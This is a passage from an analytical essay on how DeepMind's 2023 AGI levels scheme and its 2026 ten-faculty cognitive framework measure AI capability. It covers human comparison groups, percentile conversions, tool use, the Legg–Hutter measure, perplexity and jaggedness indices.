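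The 2026 taxonomy treats images less consistently. Burnell and colleagues say that AI systems can generate images directly, which people can't do, and leave such abilities for future versions. Yet they include direct text generation, even though they note that people typically produce text through movement, by writing or typing. As a result, the taxonomy has no obvious place for image generation, the ability for which the 2023 paper rated DALL-E 2 Expert.

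A more basic worry is that the list may describe human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), which proposes its own requirements, acknowledges this risk. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence available to study, so a researcher can easily mistake a human trait for a necessary one. The paper makes a stronger case for requiring causal reasoning than for requiring social intelligence or a body. The same doubt applies to social cognition, one of the faculties in DeepMind's framework. A system might discover new drugs without being able to read a face, although it would be poorly suited to discussing them with patients.

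There is also statistical evidence that might seem to count against ten separate faculties. Researchers can use factor analysis, a method for finding which test scores rise and fall together, to estimate how many distinct abilities a set of tests measures. For language models the answer has usually been very few:

- In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.
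- In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40–60%.
- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that found three factors. The largest, comprehension, was closely related to the size of the model.

These results may reflect the benchmarks more than the models. The five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* test general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, and none was designed to measure attention or social cognition. The neuropsychological paper also concludes from its own analysis that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing. Model size is another explanation, since larger models tend to do better at everything.

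Separate scores would still be useful even if a single factor explained the differences between models, because factor analysis compares models with each other, while DeepMind's framework compares them with people. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on reasoning and 20, 25 and 30 on attention, and the median adult scores 50 on both. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor is enough to describe the differences between the models. But all three models are better than the median adult at reasoning and worse at attention, which an average of the two scores would hide.

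Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised a different concern in *Import AI 450* when the framework came out. He observed that once AI systems master a test, people usually discover what was wrong with it and design another. Still, he thought DeepMind was trying hard to design tests so that a system that beat people on all ten faculties might really be a superintelligence. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious than Clark about such a result. They say that even if a system scored at the 99th percentile on every faculty, researchers would need to investigate further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

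## Capabilities rather than mechanisms

Both DeepMind papers judge an AI system by what it can do, not by how it does it. If a system translates a contract accurately, it gets credit for translating, even if nothing inside it resembles a human translator's thinking. This rule is harder to follow when the list of abilities to test comes from the study of the human mind.

### The argument in each paper

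The first of the six principles in the 2023 paper, "Capabilities, not processes", means that an AGI does not have to think as people do or be conscious. Morris and colleagues arrived at it partly by criticizing definitions that depend on what happens inside a machine. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and can understand things. Morris and colleagues thought this was impractical as a definition of AGI because scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious. They also criticized Gubrud's 1997 definition, which required systems to rival the brain in complexity. Their counterexample was the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which works well without learning as people do.

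These practical arguments show that a definition based on process would be hard to apply and might exclude capable systems, but they don't show that process is irrelevant to intelligence. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues say that research into the inner workings of neural networks may make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions of AGI.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues adopt the same principle. Their taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, so it doesn't favor any particular way of building AI. They cite the neuroscientist David Marr for the distinction between "what" and "how".

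### Marr's three levels

In 1982 Marr proposed three levels for studying anything that processes information, whether a brain or a computer. One of his examples was a cash register. The computational level is the problem the register has to solve, which is adding up prices so that the total is the same whatever order the items come in. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as adding the digits column by column. The implementation level is the physical machinery, which could be gears or electronic circuits. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three levels to AI.

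DeepMind's version of the distinction is looser than Marr's. Marr's computational level describes a problem and its ideal solution, so a cash register's problem is addition even if a fault makes it overcharge people. A test score describes what a system actually does, including its mistakes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, also treats Marr's computational level as the level of behavior.

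A tester can ignore how a system produces its answers and still require more than a run of correct ones. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a system that has learned a general method of addition with one that has memorized a huge table of sums. Suppose the table covers every pair of whole numbers up to 1,000. Both systems get full marks on a test within that range, but only the first can add 1,204 and 377. Millière and Rathkopf would call the first system competent even if its method were nothing like a person's. They call the habit of denying credit to unfamiliar methods "mechanistic chauvinism". Testers can tell the two systems apart without looking inside them by asking new questions, which is one reason the private tasks in the 2026 procedure matter.

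Knowing how a system works can still help testers decide what to ask. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is a common one. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. A test that used only round numbers would have overstated GPT-4's ability to count.

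Tests can also underrate a system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't give its answer in the format a false-belief test requires. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it has the ability being tested.

### Whether human faculties bring mechanism back in

Addition is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. Reasoning, attention and planning are harder, because psychologists developed these categories partly to explain how the human mind works. That suggests an objection to the 2026 framework:

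1. The ten faculties come from theories of the human mind.
2. Those theories define some faculties partly by a process, and not only by its results.
3. To test for a faculty defined by a process, a tester must find out whether the system uses that process.
4. Some of the tests would therefore judge how a system works, which the capabilities principle rules out.

Burnell and colleagues explicitly accept the first premise. Their definitions are evidence for the second, since they describe working memory as manipulating information "internally", for example by rotating an image in the mind, and planning as building and pruning a kind of decision tree. The third premise is doubtful because testers can often judge a process by its results.

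Burnell and colleagues remark that "automatic pattern matching" would not normally count as reasoning. Two systems might solve the same logic puzzles, one by working through the premises and the other by spotting a resemblance to puzzles in its training. The second system would probably do worse on puzzles in unfamiliar formats. But if it solved those just as well, the capabilities principle would imply that it can reason, while the remark about pattern matching would imply that it can't. The paper doesn't resolve this conflict, but the remark makes most sense as a warning against tests that a system can pass by recognizing familiar questions.

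Text perception, which people lack as a separate sense, causes less trouble. It differs from reading by sight only in how the system receives the words, which testers control by supplying either a photograph or a text file. They can then judge how well the system comprehends the words without looking inside it.

"Thought generation" is the hardest case. Burnell and colleagues define it as producing internal thoughts, in words, images or a more abstract form, that can guide decisions. They admit that such thoughts may be impossible to evaluate, but expect that examining their features and quality would be enlightening. Grading the thoughts by whether the system solves the problem would add little to the reasoning and problem-solving tests. Testers who graded the thoughts themselves would be judging a process, and would also need to compare them with people's thoughts, which they could know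 only from what people reported. The objection succeeds here, though thought generation is only one entry under one faculty.

A broader form of the objection would apply to the whole taxonomy. Piccinini and Craver (2011) argued in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that psychologists who explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones are already sketching a mechanism, with some structural details left out. Burnell and colleagues divide problem solving in this way, into steps such as retrieving knowledge and planning.

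Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver against several critics but sees a way to avoid their conclusion. If researchers can define a task independently of the mechanism that performs it, analyzing an ability through tasks differs from sketching a mechanism. Many cognitive tests seem to meet this condition. For example, a tester can ask a system to repeat a list of words a week after seeing it, without any theory of how the system stored the words.

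The framework can stay neutral about mechanisms as long as its scores only record how well a system did. But Burnell and colleagues also want the scores to help explain why models fail. A developer who blames a failed project on a low planning score assumes that the system uses the same ability for the project as for the planning test. That is a claim about how the system works, and the score alone can't prove it.

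Burnell and colleagues are most careful to separate capabilities from mechanisms when they discuss memory. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but these are mechanisms of the human brain and may not be relevant to AI. The paper therefore recommends testing only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Burnell and colleagues also expect AI to develop abilities outside their list, and note that some systems already perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distance using laser light.

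This resembles an idea that Millière and Rathkopf take from the philosopher Ali Boyle, who suggests using human abilities to guide what we look for in other minds, rather than as conditions those minds must meet. Burnell and colleagues are stricter, because in their framework a remarkable ability that people lack can't make up for a weakness in one of the ten faculties.

### A history question answered by web search

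Suppose a tester asks what year the Peace of Westphalia was signed. One system answers "1648" from what it learned in training, while another finds the same answer by searching the web. Burnell and colleagues discuss a case like the second one and conclude that the test would no longer measure the system's memory, "only its ability to search the internet".

This seems to break the principle of testing capabilities rather than mechanisms, because the two systems gave the same answer and differ only in how they got it. But disconnecting both from the web turns this into a difference in capability, because only the first system can still answer.

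A third system, with a copy of an encyclopedia in its own database, is harder to classify.

| Source of the date | Answer with web access | Answer without web access | Does it show memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1648 | 1648 | Yes |
| Encyclopedia in the system's database | 1648 | 1648 | Probably, if the method of storage doesn't matter |
| Web search | 1648 | None | No |

Burnell and colleagues discuss only the web search. Their neutrality about how memory works implies that the database counts as memory, but not everyone would accept that. A person who looks up the date in an encyclopedia on the desk hasn't remembered it. The database counts as memory only if it is part of the system, so the tester has to decide what the system includes.

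Scores from real systems show why it helps to test them both with and without search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately language models answer factual questions. One part gave the models no outside tools, while another used different questions and gave them all the same search engine. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63% correctly without tools and Claude 4.5 Opus only 31%, but with search Claude was ahead, by 73% to 64%. Averaging each model's two scores would hide this change in ranking.

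Even without tools, a model's test score depends on how often it declines to answer as well as on its memory. GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of those questions correctly, but it declined to answer about 68% and was right on about half of the rest. It may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more critical of search. They call it a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides unreliable recall of facts from training and the lack of a lasting memory for new experiences. GPT-5 scored zero on their measure of storing new long-term memories. This lack of memory is easy to expose without examining any mechanism, because a web search won't find what a user told the system in an earlier private conversation.

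### Whole systems and their tools

Burnell and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing a whole system, with its built-in tools, instead of the model alone. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has specialized parts that work together.

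The drawback is that the score then depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after getting a calculator. If a new version of a system scores higher on memory, a reader can't tell whether the model improved or the developer added a better search tool.

Taking tools away can also distort a result. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter-string analogies, such as working out how ABC became ABE and making the same change to MNO. Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version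 required counting, which the models did badly unless they could run code. If Webb and colleagues are right, a code tool makes this a better test of analogy, even though a search tool makes the history question a worse test of memory. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers must consider tool use separately for each test.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework sets one general rule, which is that people in the human baseline should get the same tools as the AI system. The instructions, examples and response format should also match. An earlier study of complicated nested sentences shows why. People did better than language models, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

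In 2023, Morris and colleagues left open whether testers should let people use tools, including AI tools, when measuring human performance. They suggested that the answer might depend on the task and how people normally do it. For instance, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, testers might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The 2026 rule starts from the AI system's tools instead. The two approaches agree when people and AI normally use the same tools, but they can differ when a person relies on a tool the AI doesn't need, such as a lane-departure warning in a car.

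The 2026 rule is also unclear about whether a built-in tool counts as part of the system. Suppose a system with a built-in calculator gets all 20 problems right on a multiplication test. Of 100 adults, 3 get full marks without a calculator and 80 do with one. If the calculator counts as part of the system, the adults work without one, and the system outscores 97 of them. If it counts as a tool, the adults get calculators too, and the system outscores only 20. Testers therefore need to report which tools the system and the adults had.

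## Who the machine is compared with

A system's percentile can change a great deal depending on which adults it is compared with and whether they have a calculator. DeepMind's two schemes use different groups of adults, so for some skills the 90th percentile is a much higher standard in the levels scheme than in the cognitive framework, and for others it is almost the same.

### Skilled adults or a cross-section of adults

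The percentiles in the levels scheme refer to skilled adults, meaning people who already have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues don't argue for this choice at length, but comparing a system with all adults would set too low a bar for some skills. Most adults can't read Japanese, so a system could outscore most of them on a Japanese translation test and still be useless as a translator. The rule also partly settles which people a machine has to match, a question Legg and Goertzel's definition of AGI left open.

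Levels of AGI compares machines with skilled adults but doesn't say how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. Suppose 200 people can program and the best 50 of them do it for a living. A system that outscores only the weakest 100 is Competent if all 200 count as skilled, but Emerging if only the professionals count, because it outscores none of them.

The cognitive framework compares AI systems with a "demographically representative sample of adults" who have at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely to see the full range of human ability. But they also want to know how a system would cope with real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. They therefore leave out children and adults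 who didn't finish school.

A broad sample also suits the abilities the framework measures. Everyone has some memory and some attention, so testers don't need to limit the sample to adults who have those abilities.

In the United States, the education requirement makes little difference. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 9% of Americans aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma in 2022. Even if a system at the 50th percentile outscored all of them, adding them to the sample would raise the system only to about the 55th percentile. The effect would be larger in a country where fewer people finish school, and Burnell and colleagues don't say which countries the sample should represent.

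### Converting one percentile into the other

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose 1,000 adults take a programming test. Only 200 of them can program, and the other 800 all score lower than every programmer. An AI system that outscores half of the programmers is Competent in the levels scheme. But it outscores 900 of the 1,000 adults (100 programmers and the 800 others), which puts it at the 90th percentile of the whole group.

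In general, if a share *s* of adults has the skill, and the system is at percentile *p* among them (written as a fraction), its percentile among all adults is:

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *p*

Here *s* is 0.2, which gives these results:

| Level in the 2023 scheme | Percentile among the 200 programmers | Percentile among all 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 90th |
| Expert | 90th | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 98th |
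| Exceptional | 99th | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 99.8th |

A system at the 99th percentile of all the adults outscores 990 people, including 190 programmers. That puts it at the 95th percentile of the programmers, so it is Expert but not Exceptional. A system at the median of all the adults outscores 500 people, none of whom can program.

The two percentiles move closer together as the skill becomes more common. If 98% of adults have it, a Competent system is at the 51st percentile of all adults. So for an ability nearly all adults have, such as following a conversation, it hardly matters which scheme's sample the testers use.

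The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for rare skills. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 adults in the comparison group are doctors. A system could outscore 990 of the adults on a test of medical knowledge and still do worse than all five doctors. The 2026 taxonomy lists medical, legal and financial knowledge under memory, so testers will face this problem if they include specialist questions.

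The formula assumes a clean division between people with the skill and people without it, but a clever beginner may outscore a weak programmer. Some of the 800 might then outscore a Competent system too, which would put the system somewhat below the 90th percentile.

### Finding enough people

Either comparison requires the scores of many individual people, and most AI benchmarks don't provide them. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a widely used toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

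Existing human baselines can be small and unusual. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, used 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. A system that outscores 35 of these 36 people is at the 97th percentile, and one that outscores all of them is at the 100th, so the sample is too small to identify the 99th. The three groups are also not a representative sample of adults.

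*RAIL* (2026), which tests how well models understand sound, came closer to DeepMind's idea by recruiting 24 people to represent the general adult population. Each answered 100 of the 640 questions, so each question had fewer than four human answers on average. The human score is an average of those answers, so it can show whether a model does better than people do on average, but not what percentage of people it outscores.

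Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to narrow samples like these and want to compare AI with the world's whole population. Since nobody can test everyone, they use language models to estimate the missing results. A model receives a question from an existing test, a description of the test-takers and the percentage who answered correctly. It then estimates what percentage of all living people would answer correctly.

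To check the method, the researchers had models predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. The method worked well on a set of public reasoning tests, with predictions off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse on TIMSS, which is a bad sign because TIMSS covers many countries and the method is meant to cover all of them.

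Romero and colleagues also suggest a different kind of scale, which doesn't depend on those estimates being right. Percentiles place the most capable people close together. The 99th and 99.9th percentiles look almost the same, although ten times as many people are above the first as above the second. On the suggested scale, the level rises by one each time the share of people who can answer a question falls by a fixed factor, such as ten. With a factor of ten, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, one in 100 is level 2, and one in 1,000 is level 3.

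The top levels of the 2023 scheme partly follow this pattern. About one skilled adult in 10 is above the Expert threshold, and one in 100 is above the Exceptional threshold. The next step would be one in 1,000, but the highest level requires outperforming everyone.

### The 99th percentile and the best person in the sample

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues describe their strongest example profile in two different ways. According to the main text, the system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. According to the caption of the chart that the text refers to, the system outperforms the "human sample maximum", the best score anyone in the sample achieved, on all ten. The mismatch is in both Google's version and the arXiv copy.

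In a sample of 1,000 adults, a system at the 99th percentile may have ten people above it on each faculty, while a system above the maximum has none. The first result resembles Exceptional in the levels scheme and the second resembles Superhuman. The match is loose because a Superhuman system has to outperform every human, not just everyone in the sample, and Exceptional refers to skilled adults.

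A footnote suggests that the version in the main text is the intended one. The footnote describes scoring at or above the maximum as "a somewhat stronger test", but adds that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

A maximum score is unreliable because it depends on a single person. Suppose testers choose 1,000 adults at random and rank them by score. The tenth-best person is at roughly the 99th percentile of the sample. In 95% of such samples, that person's true position in the whole population is between about the 98.3rd and 99.5th percentiles, which is close enough for most purposes. The top scorer's position is far less certain, with a 95% range from about the top one in 270 people to the top one in 40,000.

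A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the 99th percentile, but it also tends to raise the maximum, because it is more likely to include someone exceptional. The same system could therefore outperform everyone in a study of 100 people but not everyone in a study of 10,000 people from the same population.

Researchers often estimate uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the scores they already have and seeing how much the result varies. This doesn't help much either, because no new sample can contain a score higher than the best one already collected, so the method can't show how much better someone outside the study might be.

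The risk of missing exceptional people is also why Burnell and colleagues ask for further scrutiny of a system that scores at the 99th percentile on everything. A random sample of 1,000 adults has only about a 0.1% chance of including someone whose ability is one in a million. To find out whether a system beats everyone, testers would have to recruit the best people in each field to compete. "Levels of AGI" made this kind of comparison in 2023 when it rated AlphaFold against the world's top scientists.

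### Better than every person, or better than an organization

DeepMind's June 2026 report, *From AGI to ASI*, sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than the levels scheme does. Its definition of AGI also differs slightly from the 2023 one.

In their June report, Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Competent AGI. But Competent means the median of *skilled* adults. The median adult can't program at all, so a system could match that person at programming without being Competent. The difference disappears for abilities that nearly everyone has, but for specialized work the report's definition, taken literally, is easier to meet. Genewein and colleagues say they want only a rough description, so they may not have intended any change.

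The definition of superintelligence was clearly changed on purpose, from a system that outperforms every individual to one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every area of human activity. The suggested comparison is with tens of thousands of experts who work together well on a single problem for ten years, about as many people as in a whole specialized research field or a large corporation. The system has to reliably do better than such a group and finish perhaps ten times faster.

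The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising, because people can do more as their tools improve. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and then no system could ever meet the standard.

Suppose a system is slightly better than the best chemist at chemistry, the best lawyer at law, and so on for every other task, but only one copy of it exists and it works at human speed. It would be a superintelligence under the 2023 definition but probably not under the 2026 one, because designing a new airliner takes thousands of engineers, and one engineer slightly better than the best of them could not do all their work.

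The developer might overcome this by running 50,000 copies. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they set a high threshold partly to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a group begins. A system could therefore become superintelligent in their sense without any copy getting smarter, if the copies organized themselves well, though the report leaves open how they would do so.

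The 2026 report also notes that there is room between its two definitions. A system that only matched human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be superintelligent too, since no person is an expert in everything. The 2023 scheme names levels for part of this range, while the 2026 report deliberately makes no finer distinctions.

Nobody could carry out the comparison with tens of thousands of experts as described. The nearest substitute might be a historical test, in which testers give a system the knowledge available in 2010 and compare its results with what a research field achieved by 2020. They would have to make sure the system had not already learned those results in training, which would be difficult with a model trained on much of the internet.

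### The Legg–Hutter measure

Human percentiles can't show which of two systems is better if both outperform every human. To describe intelligence beyond that point, Genewein and colleagues use a measure proposed in 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the June report.

The Legg–Hutter score is a system's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, including games, puzzles and cooperation with others. Each task rewards the system for doing well. Simpler tasks count for more in the average. A task's complexity is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra digit halves the task's weight.

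Suppose there were only three tasks, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A generalist that earned half of the possible reward on every task would score 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 0.44. A specialist that earned the full reward on the most complex task, weighted 1/8, and nothing on the other two would score only 0.125. The real measure includes infinitely many tasks, so a chess program that can do nothing else gets very little credit however well it plays. The same preference for breadth is why the levels scheme separates narrow systems from general ones.

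AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable explanation of its surroundings and gives simpler ones a higher probability. It revises those probabilities after each observation, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when the information is likely to be useful. No other agent can have a higher weighted average, though some may do better on a particular task.

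AIXI can't run as a program because no computer could carry out the calculation, and the Legg–Hutter score can't be computed exactly either. Programs that approximate AIXI can be designed, and they improve with more computing power, but so far they are impractical. Genewein and colleagues use the score to argue that intelligence is a continuum on which the human level is not a natural stopping point. They say they don't use the score literally, and they don't calculate where AGI or superintelligence would fall on the continuum. Their definitions of both still refer to people.

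The measure doesn't require choosing which people to compare a system with, and it includes every computable task. Including them all may not be the right choice, because most computable tasks interest no one, and a system could do well on them without being much use in this world. Genewein and colleagues consider counting only tasks of "current and future human interest", but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees. Someone would also have to decide which tasks qualify, the problem Morris and colleagues faced in 2023.

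The weights can also be disputed. If the specialist's task were the simplest of the three instead of the most complex, the specialist would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a different language can change which tasks count as simple. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice, although theorists often treat it as unimportant because translating between two languages adds only a fixed amount to any program's length.

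### Measuring prediction instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that also avoids comparison with humans but that developers can calculate. It is based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options. Pachocki suggested that the measure could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" and help developers agree on limits for training. The June report gives this some theoretical support, because it treats learning to predict a huge range of text as a practical approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI.

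Comparing laboratories this way requires care because models divide text into pieces of different sizes (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16. A model that treats the word as one piece has a perplexity of 16. A model that splits it into two pieces, and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, has a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the word no better. OpenAI researchers replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for this is not hard.

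Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, raised two objections that such an adjustment would not resolve. First, a developer could probably worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Second, a limit on perplexity in the first stage of training would not restrict later training, which can also make a model more capable.

Perplexity also can't show whether a system plans or learns better than a person, which both DeepMind schemes are meant to measure. Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" as their perplexity falls through a particular range, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

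## One level or a profile of ten scores

After testers compare a system with people, they have to summarize thousands of results. The levels scheme gives one label, such as "Competent AGI", for the level the system reaches on most tasks. The cognitive framework gives ten percentiles, one for each faculty, and no overall result.

### Three example profiles

Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns that a profile might show, and say what each would suggest about a system.

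| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Below the human median on at least one faculty | Significant cognitive weaknesses; the system will probably struggle in some real situations |
| Above the median on all ten | The system can match at least half of the human sample, and will probably do well in many real situations |
| At the 99th percentile on all ten | The system can match almost anyone in the sample, though this needs further investigation |

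The "below the median" pattern covers every system that falls below the median on at least one of the ten faculties, which is a huge range. It includes a chess program that can do nothing else, as well as a system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 49th on the tenth. Knowing a system's position on each faculty is therefore much more useful than knowing its pattern.

None of the patterns marks the point at which a system becomes an AGI. In the Fortune article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) reported that the DeepMind researchers suggest an AGI would have to match the human median on all ten faculties. The paper doesn't say this. It describes the taxonomy as covering the aspects of human cognition that an AGI "should be able to match", and the median is a natural reading of "match", but the paper never specifies a percentile.

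Without a rule for combining the ten positions, some systems can't be ranked against each other. If one system is ahead on seven faculties and another on three, the profiles don't show which is closer to AGI. Levels would either rank one above the other or tie them. A regulator deciding which systems a law should cover needs a yes or no for each one, and would have to invent a combining rule to get that from the cognitive framework.

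### Jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, seven weeks before the cognitive framework, connects the two schemes. It keeps the level names from 2023 but argues that developers should also publish profiles comparing a model's abilities with people's. Its authors, who include the lead author of each scheme (Morris and Burnell), present it as their own opinion, not as DeepMind policy.

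Jaggedness is the tendency of AI to be very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the word in a 2023 study of office workers, which found that how hard a task seemed to people poorly predicted whether AI could do it.

People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris, Altman and colleagues measure jaggedness against the typical human pattern. Suppose people average 90% on a face recognition test and 20% on a test of multiplying large numbers mentally. A model that also scores 90% and 20% is perfectly smooth by this definition. A model that scores 55% on both is jagged, because it is worse than people at recognizing faces and better at multiplication.

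The paper considers profiles of cognitive abilities, practical skills such as coding, and the tasks people use AI for. Lists of cognitive abilities usually have ten to twenty categories, enough to show most of a system's strengths and weaknesses without overwhelming a reader. But researchers have yet to show that the scores predict how well a system does real work.

### From test scores to an index

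To compare results from different tests, Morris, Altman and colleagues convert each one into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the model and the average person. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If a model scores *x* on a test, and people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, then:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They then clip the result, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman ability could dominate the calculation, and a task that nobody can do might produce an infinite score. They admit that the upper limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a human standard such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1).

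Their example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (questions right) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
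| z-score in mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (percent right) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 | 75 |
| z-score in visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score, for instance, is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model is in about the top 3% of competitors in mathematics and, with a score of −1.02, in about the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning.

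The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's own z-scores. For *N* tasks with an average z-score of *z̄*, it is:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the distance is 3.01, so the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro the distance is about 1.82, so the index is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, and it is also smoother because it improved more at visual reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

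Two tests can't establish how jagged either model is, and Morris, Altman and colleagues say that the example only illustrates the method. In the example, the index also depends heavily on the choice of test and comparison group. The mathematics baseline is a group of competitors, whom the paper counts as experts, while the visual baseline is closer to the general public. If ordinary adults took AIME and averaged 1 correct answer out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would be 8.1, clipped to 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 even with the same answers.

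The tests also have different ceilings. Full marks give a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because people do better on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would therefore have an index of 0.47 and still appear slightly jagged.

An index of 0 means that a model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. The model could be far better than people or far worse, so the index is of little use without the average z-score.

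### The floor of a system's abilities

In their discussion of jaggedness, Morris, Altman and colleagues write that "the floor level of general capability determines the 'level' of AGI progress", citing the 2023 paper. But in that paper a system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so a few worse results don't lower it. If "floor" has its ordinary meaning of the lowest result, a single bad result would lower the level.

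The paper supports both readings. It describes AGI as a floor "across all skills", which suggests that no skill may fall below it, but its introduction refers to a general floor "despite lagging valleys of lower performance", which suggests that some skills may. The looser reading is compatible with the 2023 rule. The stricter one would change the scheme a great deal, and the paper doesn't state that such a change is intended.

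Whichever they mean, they don't think tracking the floor is enough. A model with a modest floor and a few extreme strengths could transform parts of society long before it counted as an AGI. For example, strength in coding or an unusual talent for learning new skills could speed up AI research. They also suspect that the floor limits what those strengths can achieve, since a brilliant mathematician with almost no memory or ability to plan would not accomplish much. A Competent AGI with the right strengths might have effects that people expected only from an Expert one.

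For this reason they recommend using the index alongside a level. A system can be at the human level on average without being much like a human, and its level alone wouldn't show this. They concede that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at, but they expect it to last.

Burnell and colleagues cited the January paper in their March cognitive framework to explain why many kinds of profile are possible. They expressed profiles in percentiles instead of z-scores and did not adopt the index or attach a level to them.

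### One weak faculty

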